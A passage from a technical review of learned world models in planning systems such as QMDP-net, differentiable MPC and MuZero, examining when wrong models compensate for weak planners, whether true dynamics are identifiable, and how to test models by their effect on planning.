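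QMDP itself works well on the 18×18 grid, so these results suggest that if QMDP-net's learned model compensates for anything there, it probably compensates for the shared kernel.

### Where did the better choices come from?

QMDP-net outperformed QMDP, the planner that generated its training demonstrations. But it was trained only on the successful demonstrations, and when Karkus and colleagues included the failures too, the network did no better than QMDP.

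This result limits what the planner's structure can explain. Training only on successful demonstrations gave the network information that QMDP did not have about which of its decisions had turned out well. If QMDP stayed at a junction until time ran out, for example, the training set excluded that episode. The network therefore learned a model that made QMDP act as it had in its successful episodes, and this model also worked in many places where QMDP with the correct model would have failed.

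Karkus and colleagues trained two general-purpose networks on the same data, which provides a check on whether the selected demonstrations were enough by themselves, without a planner or a learned model.

| Task | QMDP | QMDP-net | Convolutional network with LSTM | Simple recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29×29 maze | 63.2% | 98.0% | 9.2% | 9.8% |
| Hallway2 | 37.3% | 82.9% | 77.8% | 68.0% |

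In the maze, the demonstrations were clearly not enough to explain QMDP-net's lead over QMDP. On Hallway2, however, both general-purpose networks also did far better than QMDP, and they have no planner, so their success can't come from a wrong model offsetting a planner's weakness. Much of QMDP-net's lead on Hallway2 could therefore come from the selected demonstrations. QMDP-net may still have learned a model that compensates for its planner, but its success rate on Hallway2 is weak evidence of this.

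The expert in the 2019 experiments was a near-optimal SARSOP policy, so the results do not depend on selected QMDP demonstrations. Joint training had access to this expert's choices, while separate training did not. But a general-purpose network that imitated the same expert succeeded in only 22.2 per cent of trials with a hidden position, compared with 99.6 per cent for the jointly trained filter and planner. The expert provided information about good behaviour, and the compensating model let a simple planner use it in new mazes.

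### Compensation or plain error

A learned model that differs from the true one may simply be bad. One can test this by running the same planner with the true model and scoring both policies with the true reward. The learned model's errors compensate for some other flaw if its policy scores higher, and do more harm than good if it scores lower.

*Modeling What Changes* (2026) reports a clear case of model errors harming planning. A simulated robot had to push an object to a goal, and the planner solved every episode when it used the true simulator. It solved none with either of two learned models, although random actions solved 15 per cent. One of the models predicted that untouched objects would move 5 to 10 centimetres. The researchers had trained both models to predict, and the planner tried actions that led to situations unlike those in the training data.

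The comparison sometimes gives mixed results. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) had a language model write POMDPs as computer programs, then ran these and hand-written true models in the same filter and planner. The table gives average rewards for six of their tasks.

| Task | True models | Learned models |
|---|---|---|
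| Four rooms | 0.379 | 0.433 |
| Lava | 0.564 | 0.594 |
| Corners | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Unlock | 0.748 | 0.357 |
| Block | 0.256 | 0.163 |
| Minesweeper (easy) | 0.762 | 0.676 |

The learned models' small leads in the first two rows don't establish compensation. The lead on Lava is well within measurement uncertainty, and on Four rooms most of the programs the language model wrote in a single attempt matched the true environment exactly.

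Because the models are programs, Six and colleagues could compare them with the truth in every state. In Lava, the agent can step into lava, which ends the episode without a reward. Half of the runs ended with a model in which the agent can't enter lava. Stepping into lava is a bad choice under either model, so this error doesn't change the best action in any state.

In Block, a gripper moves along a row of three columns. Some learned models predicted that a gripper moving past one end of the row would reappear at the other, but it actually stays where it is. These models predicted five sixths of all transitions correctly, yet every episode that used one of them earned nothing, while episodes with an exact model earned 0.257 on average. The planner rated the false shortcut above the real route, so it kept trying to take it. Six and colleagues conclude that overvaluing an inferior action is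 harmless unless the error makes that action look best, in which case it is fatal.

We therefore can't tell from the size of an error whether it is harmful. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compared three models of a simple two-room task and found that their one-step prediction errors differed by up to a factor of seven. More accurate models were better at reaching nearby goals, but the least accurate one was by far the best at reaching distant goals. This might be compensation, but Singh tested only one training run of each model and did not run the planner with the true dynamics.

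A perfect model also can't remove a weakness in the planner. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested a robot-arm planner that predicts five steps ahead and chooses the actions that bring it closest to a target. With the real simulator as its model, its success rate fell from 92 to 41 per cent as the target moved from five to twenty steps away. A learned model reached 40 per cent at twenty steps, so its prediction errors were not the main problem. Alrasheed and colleagues had trained this model to predict, so its training did not push it to represent two real steps as one, which the puddle model did. They improved the results by changing the planning problem. Giving the planner nearby subgoals from an expert raised success on complete tasks from 30 to 76 per cent.

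### A model fitted to one planner and one task

Karkus, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that compensation makes a model less reusable, but they consider this acceptable when no better structure is known. In the second puddle example, a model with a failure probability of 0.6 predicts that crossing ten cells will take 25 attempts on average, rather than the correct 17 or so. A planner that handled the whole belief would also be too cautious with this model, because it would account for the same uncertainty twice.

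Running the same planner for longer can eventually lower a network's success rate when its model is learned. Karkus and colleagues trained QMDP-net on 30×30 grids with 90 rounds of value iteration, then used it on maps of real buildings. On a map of part of an MIT building, its success rate rose from 86.2 per cent with 90 rounds to 96.0 per cent with 180, then fell to 91.4 per cent with 450. With a true model, further rounds should bring the values closer to the correct ones. They suggest that the learned model can overfit to the number of rounds used in training.

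A model trained for good decisions under one reward can lead to bad ones when the reward changes. Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*. An agent moves 1.5 units per step in one direction and 5 in the other, but its model can represent only one step length. The training reward depended only on the first direction, so a model trained for good decisions learned a length close to 1.5. If a new reward makes the second direction matter, an agent that expects such short steps will overshoot and go over a cliff. A model trained for accuracy learned the average, 3.25, and usually transferred better to new rewards, even though that length is wrong in both directions.

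In a simulation of cancer treatment, Sharma and colleagues found that a model trained for accuracy predicted the drug's concentration with a typical error of 0.14, compared with 3.94 for a model trained for decisions. As a remedy, they trained the model on a range of rewards that a doctor might later choose, while requiring it to do well on the original reward. The resulting policies held up better when the reward changed, but the model's typical error was still 1.70.

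## Could training recover the true model even in principle?

The models in the previous section were wrong because a wrong model suited a weak planner, but a network with a perfect planner could also learn a wrong model. Several models might fit the training data equally well, or training might settle on a poor model when a better one exists. An experimenter can often tell which has happened from the loss. If the data don't determine the model, the loss can reach its minimum while the parameters are wrong, and more training won't help. If training is stuck, the loss stays above its minimum, and a new random start may fix the problem.

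### Eight random starts

Amos, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control*, tested whether a controller could learn a system's dynamics by imitating an expert. The expert and the learner planned five steps ahead with the same costs and the same limits on their controls. The system followed a linear rule:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ

The state x and the control u each consist of three numbers, so A and B are 3×3 matrices. The expert used the true matrices. The learner started with random ones and had to find all 18 entries by matching the expert's plans.

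Four of the eight runs reached the true parameters and imitated the expert perfectly. The other four got stuck in local minima, where any small change to the parameters makes the imitation worse, and their models were far from the truth. Planning with a given A and B is a convex problem here, so the planner can't get stuck this way, but finding A and B is a non-convex problem. An experimenter could have rejected the stuck runs without knowing the true parameters, because those runs imitated the expert imperfectly.

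Amos and colleagues describe this as learning from controls alone, but the loss they print compares whole planned trajectories. Comparing the planned states as well as the controls would reveal much more about A and B.

*Differentiable Implicit Layers* (Look et al., 2020) trained a controller only on the expert's controls, and all five runs came close to the true dynamics. The system was a weight on a damped spring, with four unknown numbers instead of 18. Each run also started from a roughly correct model, because the starting table was the true one, whose entries were 0, 1 and −1, with each entry changed by at most 0.5.

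QMDP-net starts from random kernels, so it has no such help. Karkus and colleagues published the kernels of only one trained network, so readers can't tell whether other random starts would have led to the same kernels. Training several networks from different starts would be a simple check. If they reached the same loss with different kernels, even after matching the action labels, the data would not have determined the kernels.

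Sometimes no parameter setting gives the true model. In another experiment by Amos and colleagues, the expert controlled a pendulum with friction and a wind-like force, but the learner's model had no terms for either. Training the model to predict the next state gave slightly better predictions than training it to imitate the expert, but worse imitation, so the best approximation depended on whether the goal was prediction or imitation. QMDP-net has a similar limitation because its shared kernels can represent motion in open space but not the effect of walls.

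### Two POMDPs with the same observations

Training cannot determine some parameters, however well it works. For example, the motion of a pendulum driven by a motor at its pivot depends on its mass, its length and the strength of gravity. Doubling the length and gravity while dividing the mass by four leaves the motion unchanged, so even a perfect recording of it could not determine all three.

Hidden states make the true model harder to recover. Shaw and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, their method recovers a POMDP's transitions only between groups of states. Two states are in the same group if they give every observation with the same probability under each action that has an invertible transition matrix (one that lets you calculate the state probabilities before the action from those after it). If no two states have the same observation probabilities under these actions,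 each group contains one state and the method recovers the whole model.

No other method could always do better, because different POMDPs can produce identical observations. Shaw and colleagues construct a pair with three states in a row and three actions:

- "Sense" leaves the state unchanged and gives a reading of 1 at the left end and 0 elsewhere.
- "Reset" gives the same reading and then moves the system to the left end.
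- "Float" moves the system at random and always gives a reading of 0.

The two POMDPs differ only in how the system floats. Shaw and colleagues compute the second float matrix from the first, T, as P T P⁻¹, where P has rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.95, 0.05). Each entry in the table gives the probabilities of floating to states 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| Present state | First POMDP | Second POMDP | Second POMDP with states 2 and 3 swapped |
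|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.074, 0.526 | 0.4, 0.526, 0.074 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0, 0.474, 0.526 | 0.475, 0.126, 0.399 |
| 3 (right end) | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.475, 0.399, 0.126 | 0, 0.526, 0.474 |

Most of the difference comes from swapped labels, as with the planner's actions in QMDP-net. But no relabelling makes the last column match the first POMDP.

The observation probabilities match exactly. In both POMDPs, "sense" gives a 1 with probability 0.4 after a reset and one float, 0.41 after two floats, and 0.314 after three. With the labels swapped, the second POMDP floats from state 1 to state 2 slightly more often than the first (0.526 against 0.5) but returns slightly less often (0.475 against 0.5), so the probability of going from state 1 to state 2 and back is 0.25 in both.

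These two POMDPs belong to a continuous family. Replacing 0.95 in P with any number from 5/6 up to 1, and 0.05 with 1 minus that number, gives another valid POMDP with the same observations. At 5/6, after the same relabelling, the probability of floating from the left end straight to the right end is zero, compared with 0.1 in the first POMDP. So even with unlimited data, we couldn't tell whether that jump ever happens.

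Neither model in the pair includes rewards. If the agent received a reward that depended on the hidden state, the reward would be another observation and might distinguish the two models. The ambiguity does not harm a planner whose goals concern only observations, because both models predict observations correctly. It matters if someone later gives the planner a goal about the hidden state, such as "reach state 3".

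Shaw and colleagues tested goals of this kind in a simulated hallway where the model was fully recoverable. They learned the model, then tried to make the planner keep the system in the middle, where the readings were ambiguous. When they rewarded the readings typical of the middle, the planner made unnecessary resets, because being unsure of the position produced the same mixture of readings as being in the middle. Rewarding the middle state itself gave the right behaviour once the learned transitions were accurate enough.

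They also tried expectation-maximization, a standard method that alternates between estimating the hidden states and refitting the model. It repeatedly produced models that predicted future observations correctly but had the wrong transition and observation probabilities.

### What QMDP-net's map and initial belief settle

Without a map, the 18×18 grid would be a hard case for these methods. The four binary sensors can distinguish at most 16 kinds of cell, and a typical map has about 243 free cells, so many of them would fall into the same group.

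QMDP-net avoids most of this ambiguity because the map and the initial belief tie each state to a cell. In some episodes, the initial belief puts all the probability on a single cell. A known starting state would also distinguish the two POMDPs in the table. If the system could be started in state 2, one float followed by "sense" would give a 1 with probability 0.5 in the first POMDP and 0.475 in the relabelled second one.

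If a network had to predict the sensor readings from every possible known starting cell, a transformation like P would have to leave each of those cells unchanged, so only the identity transformation would be possible. The network's design narrows the possibilities further. Each kernel sums to one, which leaves only 40 of the filter's weights free, and the same kernels have to work on every training map.

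QMDP-net's training loss measures errors in actions, not in predicted readings, and the expert's action is the one with the highest of five values. A small error in the filter kernels changes the belief slightly and usually won't change which action has the highest value. The demonstrations therefore narrow the range of possible filter kernels without determining them exactly, though a large error, such as reversing a direction, would quickly raise the loss.

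The planner kernels are less restricted, because larger learned rewards can make up for kernels that ignore failed moves. The map identifies the cells but doesn't prevent the rewards from compensating in this way.

### Models that are equal for planning

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise account of which wrong models are good enough for a planner. Their theory covers problems in which the agent can observe the state. It starts from a single planning update. For a policy π, which gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state, and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the update is:

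(U v)(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) v(s′)]

A model here includes both rewards and transitions. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every pairing of a policy with a function.

In an example world with two states, a cell and a goal, a robot that moves from the cell reaches the goal with probability 0.75 and otherwise stays in the cell. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 16 and ends the episode, so the expected reward for a move is 12. With a discount factor of 0.8, the policy of always moving has a value of 15 in the cell, because 12 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 15 = 15.

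In one false model, moves never fail and each earns a reward of 15. The table shows the cell's updated value under both models.

| Value assigned to the cell and the goal | Update with the true model | Update with the false model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 0 and 0 | 12 | 15 |

If the set contains only the first function, the false model is value equivalent to the true one, and so is every model with a success probability p and a reward of 3 + 12p. Adding the second function forces the reward to be 12, so p must be 0.75 and only the true model remains.

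Grimm and colleagues prove that enlarging either set can only shrink the class of equivalent models or leave it the same, and that with all policies and all functions only a perfect model remains. They also calculate how fast it shrinks when the rewards are known. In a world with |S| states and |A| actions, m sufficiently different policies and k linearly independent functions leave at most this many dimensions of freedom in the transition model:

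|S| (|S| |A| − m k)

For an 18×18 grid with five actions, an unrestricted transition model has 523,260 free numbers. Five policies that together cover every action in every cell are enough, but the bound reaches zero only with 324 independent functions. QMDP-net needs far fewer functions because it uses the same kernels in every cell. If the rewards were known, a single function would give one equation per cell for each kernel's eight free weights, which would normally be more than enough. So the ambiguity in QMDP-net's planner comes mainly from learning the rewards at the same time, and from a loss that requires the right actions but not the right values.

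Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence explains the success of value iteration networks, the design that QMDP-net extends. They also prove that when the available models are limited, the most likely transition model may give wrong updates even though another available model would give exactly the right ones.

### False models that survive every policy

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the definition, requiring only that the model give each policy in the set its true value, not that it update arbitrary functions correctly. Many false models can then qualify even if the set contains every policy. In an extreme case, if no action ever earned a reward, every policy would have a value of zero, and any transition model with zero rewards would qualify.

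The two-state world has two deterministic policies, always moving and always staying. Moving has a value of 15 and staying, which earns nothing, has a value of 0. The false model gets both values right, but it is wrong about a policy that tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to move, which has a value of 12 in the true model and 12.5 in the false one. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model gives every deterministic policy its true value, the best policy in the model is also best in the real environment, so such errors don't matter to a planner that looks for the best policy.

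That guarantee applies to an agent that can observe its state. QMDP also depends on how much worse the other actions are, and a model of this kind can get that wrong. Suppose the robot can also take a rough path with the same chance of reaching the goal but a penalty of 4 per attempt. Always taking the rough path is worth 10, so a model without failed moves gives it a reward of 10. In the real task, a robot that tries the rough path once can switch to the better path if it fails, so trying it once is worth 8 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 15 = 11. In the model, trying it once is worth only 10 because there are no failures to recover from. The better path is worth 15 in both models, so a robot that knows its position chooses correctly. A robot that is unsure of its position averages such values over several cells, and an error of 1 can change its choice.

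### Extracting the dynamics from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. If an agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can query its policy can calculate the environment's true transition probabilities to within a known error. This holds however the agent was trained and whether or not it contains a labelled model.

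The theorem assumes a finite environment whose probabilities never change, at least two actions, and some route from every state to every other. The agent observes the state fully and follows a deterministic policy that depends on the goal it receives. Goals can be sequences, such as reaching one cell and then another, or a choice between sequences. The depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the recovered probability P̂ of a transition with true probability P is then at most:

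|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof gives the agent a choice between two bets on how often a certain move will succeed in ten tries. If the agent's first action is a, it has to succeed at most k times. If its first action is b, it has to succeed more than k times. Repeating the choice with different values of k shows how many successes the agent's policy is suited to. The table shows the chances of meeting each condition when the move succeeds with probability 0.8.

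| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | More than 7 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 8 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | At most 9 |

An optimal agent switches bets at k = 8, which indicates a success rate of about 0.8. An agent that planned as if moves never failed would expect ten successes and would still bet on more than nine. It would win that bet 11 per cent of the time, while the opposite bet would win 89 per cent of the time. The model without failed moves therefore does badly on this task, although it works perfectly well for reaching a goal in open space.

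This is why the theorem doesn't conflict with value equivalence. Many different models can be good enough for a narrow set of tasks, but Richens and colleagues choose tasks that rule out the wrong models. QMDP-net has only had to reach one marked cell while avoiding obstacles, and its input can't encode a bet on the number of successful moves, so its high success rate doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues also prove that even an optimal agent need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities if it is concerned only with the immediate result of its next action.

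The error bound falls slowly with depth. For P = 0.8, a failure rate δ of 0.1 and a depth of 100, it is 0.06. The estimate can miss rare transitions entirely. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, the bound for a perfect agent at the same depth is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so the estimate could be zero.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the dynamics from agents that failed completely at some goals. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents could handle.

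The recovered probabilities describe the environment. Richens and colleagues say they are not trying to find the model the agent uses to choose its actions, which is an important limit for someone inspecting a planning network. A network could have a wrong planner kernel and rewards that compensate for it, and if it handled the bets well, the procedure would return the true 0.8 instead of the number in the kernel. To recover the agent's own model, they would assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to that model, rather than in the real environment. The same procedure then returns the model the agent acts on.

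For agents that learn Q values without an explicit model, *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives conditions under which the Q values for many goals determine the dynamics. Its method also worked in experiments that broke those conditions. But QMDP-net computes its Q images from its own kernels and rewards, so solving for the transitions that produced them would return the planner kernels, which anyone can already read directly.

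### Uneven competence and hidden states

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that real agents are good at some goals and bad at others. They prove that if a deterministic policy depends only on the present state and is not optimal, no bound below 1 on its failure rate holds for goals of every depth. This result weakens the suggestion by Richens and colleagues that an agent with a high failure rate must still have a very accurate model if it can pursue deep enough goals. It doesn't contradict their theorem at a fixed depth, and their proof needs only a small subset of the goals.

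Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. If the agent's failure rate on those goals is below one half, the error is at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With the same numbers as before, this bound is 0.026 instead of 0.06. Their procedure needs the true probability, which a simulator can supply, and certifies the transition only if that probability falls within the range implied by the agent's choices. They prove that for transitions that fail this test, a model built from the agent's behaviour can differ substantially from the real dynamics.

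*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't observe the state, provided that their failure rate is below one half. The proof works even if every state looks the same. The agent makes its bet with its first action and then moves at random, which is good enough because the goals have no time limit, though it may win without ever finding out. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking longer might make the result false.

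The extension depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals concern only observations, an optimal agent does not need to know the underlying dynamics, which fits the result of Shaw and colleagues. But an agent may have no way to become competent at goals about hidden states. In the three-state system, for example, an agent could bet on whether 20 floats from the left end will include at least one jump straight to the right end. If the jump has a probability of 0.1, betting on it wins 88 per cent of the time. In the member of the family where the jump never happens, the same bet always loses. Both systems produce the same observations, so an agent that learned from observations alone would have no basis for choosing which way to bet.

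## How can a learned model be tested by what it does?

Comparing a learned kernel's weights with the true ones doesn't show whether the model is good enough for planning, because some errors spoil no plans, while even a small error in the wrong place can spoil all of them. Many newer systems have no kernels to compare, because their models work on numbers with no assigned meaning. In both cases, an experimenter can run the model and check the results against the simulator.

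### Replacing one part with the truth

The most direct test is to replace one learned part with its true version and plan again. If the plan improves, the error in that part was making the plan worse. If the plan gets worse, the other parts had probably adapted to the error. If it hardly changes, either the learned part was good enough or something else is limiting the plan.

Shankar and colleagues reported replanning accuracies from a test of this kind. With the true reward, replacing the learned transitions with the true ones raises accuracy from 95.6 per cent to 100 per cent, by definition. The same replacement lowers accuracy from 65.1 to 63.5 per cent when the reward is learned. We would expect this pattern if the learned reward had adapted to errors in the learned transitions.

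A gap of 1.6 points is too small to establish this. Replanning accuracy covers every state, so a single trained network's score has no sampling error. But Shankar and colleagues give no error bars and don't say how many networks they trained, so the gap might reverse with different random starting weights. Their results for other training methods give some idea of how much the numbers vary. All the rewards in this table are learned.

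| Training method | Accuracy with learned transitions | Accuracy with true transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned filter, standard settings | 65.1% | 63.5% |
| Learned filter, demonstrations not shuffled | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| Learned filter, reward updated after every step | 65.4% | 63.9% |
| Learned filter, adaptive learning rate (RMSProp) | 45.1% | 43.9% |
| Weighted counting | 45.1% | 49.2% |
| Naive counting | 50.2% | 53.4% |

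Using the true transitions lowers accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points in all four rows with a learned filter. The four rewards probably share one learned transition model, so these rows are closer to one observation than to four. Training on the demonstrations without shuffling them changed accuracy more, by 2.9 points.

The gain of about 30 points from restoring the true reward is much harder to attribute to chance. In the two counting rows, the true transitions helped by three or four points, so the transition errors did some harm there.

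### Planning for longer than in training

An experimenter can also change K, the number of planning rounds, without retraining QMDP-net. Karkus and colleagues trained the network on 30×30 grids with K = 90, then tested it on maps of four real buildings with K = 90, 180 and 450. On the MIT map, success rose and then fell as K increased. The table shows the success rates, with ordinary QMDP on the true model for comparison.

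| Building | Grid size | QMDP | K = 90 | K = 180 | K = 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Research Lab | 100×101 | 90.2% | 40.8% | 83.4% | 94.4% |
| Freiburg, building 079 | 139×57 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 93.2% | 92.0% |
| Belgioioso Castle | 151×35 | 95.8% | 60.0% | 90.6% | 95.4% |
| MIT, part of the CSAIL building | 41×83 | 94.4% | 86.2% | 96.0% | 91.4% |

(The paper's main results give 93.2 per cent at Freiburg as the figure for 450 rounds, but its appendix assigns that figure to 180.)

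The improvement from 90 to 180 rounds is weak evidence about the model's accuracy, because after 90 rounds the goal's location has not yet affected the values of cells more than 90 moves away. The Intel map has the longest routes, at 85.4 steps on average for QMDP, and the network improved most there. Routes at MIT average only 42.6 steps, so the network already did fairly well there with 90 rounds.

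The later decline at MIT is more informative, because extra rounds can expose an error in a learned model that was harmless at the depth used in training. Suppose the model assigns a reward of 1 to every round spent at the goal, which is 20 moves away, and wrongly assigns 1.2 to every round spent in an oddly shaped corner, 80 moves away in the other direction. Without discounting, a plan of 90 rounds is worth 70 at the goal and 12 in the corner. With 180 rounds the totals are 160 and 120, and with 450 they are 430 and 444, so the robot heads for the corner. The error in the reward is the same at every depth, but training with 90 rounds on small maps would rarely have revealed it.

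Chance could explain the decline in success rate at Freiburg, but probably not at MIT. All the success rates are multiples of 0.2 per cent, which fits 500 trials per map. If there were 500, the fall of 4.6 points at MIT is about three standard errors and the fall of 1.2 points at Freiburg is less than one. Between 180 and 450 rounds, the average completed trip also grew longer, from 48.5 to 53.8 steps at MIT and from 81.1 to 91.4 at Freiburg. Extra failures would tend to shorten the average by removing the hardest trips, so the routes themselves probably got worse.

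Because the robot's position is hidden, QMDP can get stuck even with perfect values, so better values don't guarantee more success. The missing control is a run of QMDP with the true model for 90, 180 and 450 rounds, which would show whether a drop in success comes from QMDP itself or from the learned model. If QMDP's success rate levelled off with the true model while the network's fell, the learned model would be causing the drop.

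### Asking about unfamiliar policies

MuZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, plans with a learned model that has no labelled transitions. It encodes each observation as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. A dynamics network predicts the next hidden state and the reward for any action. MuZero is trained only to predict rewards, values and action choices correctly, so the goal is value equivalence rather than an accurate model of the game. A tree search uses the model to simulate many sequences of actions. One network, the policy prior, suggests promising actions, and another estimates the value of the state where each sequence ends.

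He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, checked how well such models predict the rewards of different policies. They trained 30 agents each for Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 for the Atari game Breakout, although their list of settings for Breakout has only ten random seeds. From a given state, they ran the same h actions in the model and in the simulator, and compared the discounted rewards:

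error = |Σₖ γᵏ rₖ − Σₖ γᵏ r̂ₖ|, for k = 0 to h − 1

Here rₖ is the simulator's reward at step k and r̂ₖ is the model's. To score a whole policy, they averaged the difference over the action sequences the policy would produce.

They began with the easiest case, each agent's own policy, which had generated its training data. They reported the errors in graphs rather than tables, so the trends are clearer than the sizes. The error was close to zero over one or two steps, then grew with every increase in the horizon, up to the ten steps (five in Breakout) used in training. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for this policy.

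He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games, or 256 sequences per state in each game. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three games, the error grew as the sequences became less likely.

Many of those sequences are ones no sensible player would choose, so He and colleagues also used each model to evaluate policies from other stages of the same agent's training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models had large errors on the better policies that the agent learned later. A search can't find a better policy if the model evaluates it wrongly. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn different rewards. Over 50 steps, the errors were much larger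 and the pattern was clearer.

Finally, they tested planning by removing the value network, estimating values with random play inside the model, and running the search with and without the policy prior. Without the prior, planning with the learned model was somewhat useful in Cart Pole, though far less than planning with the true simulator, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, planning improved on the prior's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. The prior favours familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate, so it keeps the search away from the model's worst errors. A complete system can therefore play well even when planning with its model would fail without the prior.

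A swap can also fail to improve performance because planning no longer matters much. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested trained MuZero agents with larger searches than in training, or with the true simulator in place of the learned model. They found that planning helps mostly during training, by producing better data and better targets for the policy. If a trained agent's policy network already picks good actions, the agent has little to gain from a true model, even if its learned model is poor.

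### Decoding what the model predicts

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the game. They trained one MuZero model each for 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They had the dynamics network predict up to 20 steps ahead, decoded the predicted states and compared them with the real positions.

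The board positions stayed clear for a few steps but were blurry by the twentieth. In the Atari games, small moving objects blurred or vanished. When Guei and colleagues followed whole Atari games, predictions made five steps ahead stayed close to the real screens, but predictions made from the start of the game did not. During training, these models also predicted five steps ahead.

The decoder itself can make a picture blurry. In Breakout, it missed the ball even in states encoded directly from the real screen, so a missing ball isn't evidence that the dynamics network is wrong. Training the decoder also changes the system being tested. The average score in Ms. Pacman was 4,529 with a decoder and 3,733 without one, although Guei and colleagues found no consistent effect across the games.

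They also varied the size of the search, much as Karkus and colleagues varied K. More simulations per move improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, where the agent already scored close to the maximum. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. The search averages many predicted values, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 predicted steps had a much smaller error than single predictions. Averaging can't remove errors that are all in the same direction, and in Pong it barely changed the error.

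### Changing one action

A planner compares actions, so its model has to predict how the outcome would differ if the robot did something else. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, measure this directly. They run the simulator twice from the same state, changing only the first action the second time, and record the difference in outcome, Δ. The model's predictions for the same two runs give a predicted difference, Δ̂. Their score over all tests i simplifies to:

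AP = Σᵢ ‖Δ̂ᵢ − Δᵢ‖ / Σᵢ ‖Δᵢ‖

A perfect model scores 0, and a model that ignores the change scores 1. A score above 1 is worse than ignoring it.

Suppose we change the robot's action from west to east on the stochastic grid. In open space, its average displacement changes by 1.6 cells, from 0.8 west to 0.8 east. A kernel with no failed moves predicts a change of 2 cells, which is off by 0.4, so it scores 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25. A model with the west and east labels swapped predicts a change of the right size in the wrong direction, so it scores 2.

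Gaggar and colleagues tested TD-MPC2, a robot-control system that plans with a learned hidden state, on two simulated tasks: pushing a cube and inserting a peg. They ran 34,400 tests per task, making eight random changes at each of 86 starting points in each of 50 recorded runs. They retrained only the dynamics predictor, on 100,000 interactions from one of three sources. The table shows the results five steps after a change of size 0.2.

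| Training data | Push, prediction error | Push, AP | Peg, prediction error | Peg, AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 0.039 | 0.72 | 0.154 | 1.39 |
| Demonstrations with random noise in the actions | 0.033 | 0.62 | 0.120 | 0.75 |
| Even sweep of the workspace | 0.135 | 2.28 | 0.218 | 1.53 |
| Best possible score | – | 0.37 | – | 0.19 |

The best possible score is above 0 because Gaggar and colleagues use a linear formula to read positions from the hidden state, and the formula adds some error of its own.

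The clearest result is from the peg task, one step after the change. The predictors trained on plain and noisy demonstrations had the same prediction error, 0.025, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have distinguished them. But the predictor trained on plain demonstrations had an AP score of 0.89, hardly better than a model that ignores the change, while the one trained on noisy demonstrations had a better score of 0.65. QMDP-net also learns from expert demonstrations without added noise, so its planner may be similarly unreliable about actions the expert seldom took.

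The ranking wasn't the same everywhere. One step after the change in the pushing task, the predictor trained on noisy demonstrations scored 1.31 and the one trained on plain demonstrations scored 0.76. Gaggar and colleagues leave open how closely the score relates to success at planning. The two can differ, because the kernel without failed moves scores 0.25 but could still produce perfect plans in open space.

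### Ranking plans and predicting rewards

Another test checks only whether the model ranks plans correctly. In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) built OneLife, a system that plays one unguided episode of a survival game and then writes a model of the game as a collection of short programs. For each of three tasks, they wrote a good plan and a poor one, ran each plan ten times in the model and in the real game, and compared the average rewards.

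| Good plan | Poor plan | Rewards in the game | Rewards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a sword, then fight zombies | Fight at once | 2.0 and 1.0 | 2.03 and 1.67 |
| Make a pickaxe, then mine stone | Mine at once | 3.0 and 0.0 | 3.0 and 0.0 |
| Make every sword at one table | Build a new table for each sword | 4.0 and 2.0 | 4.0 and 2.0 |
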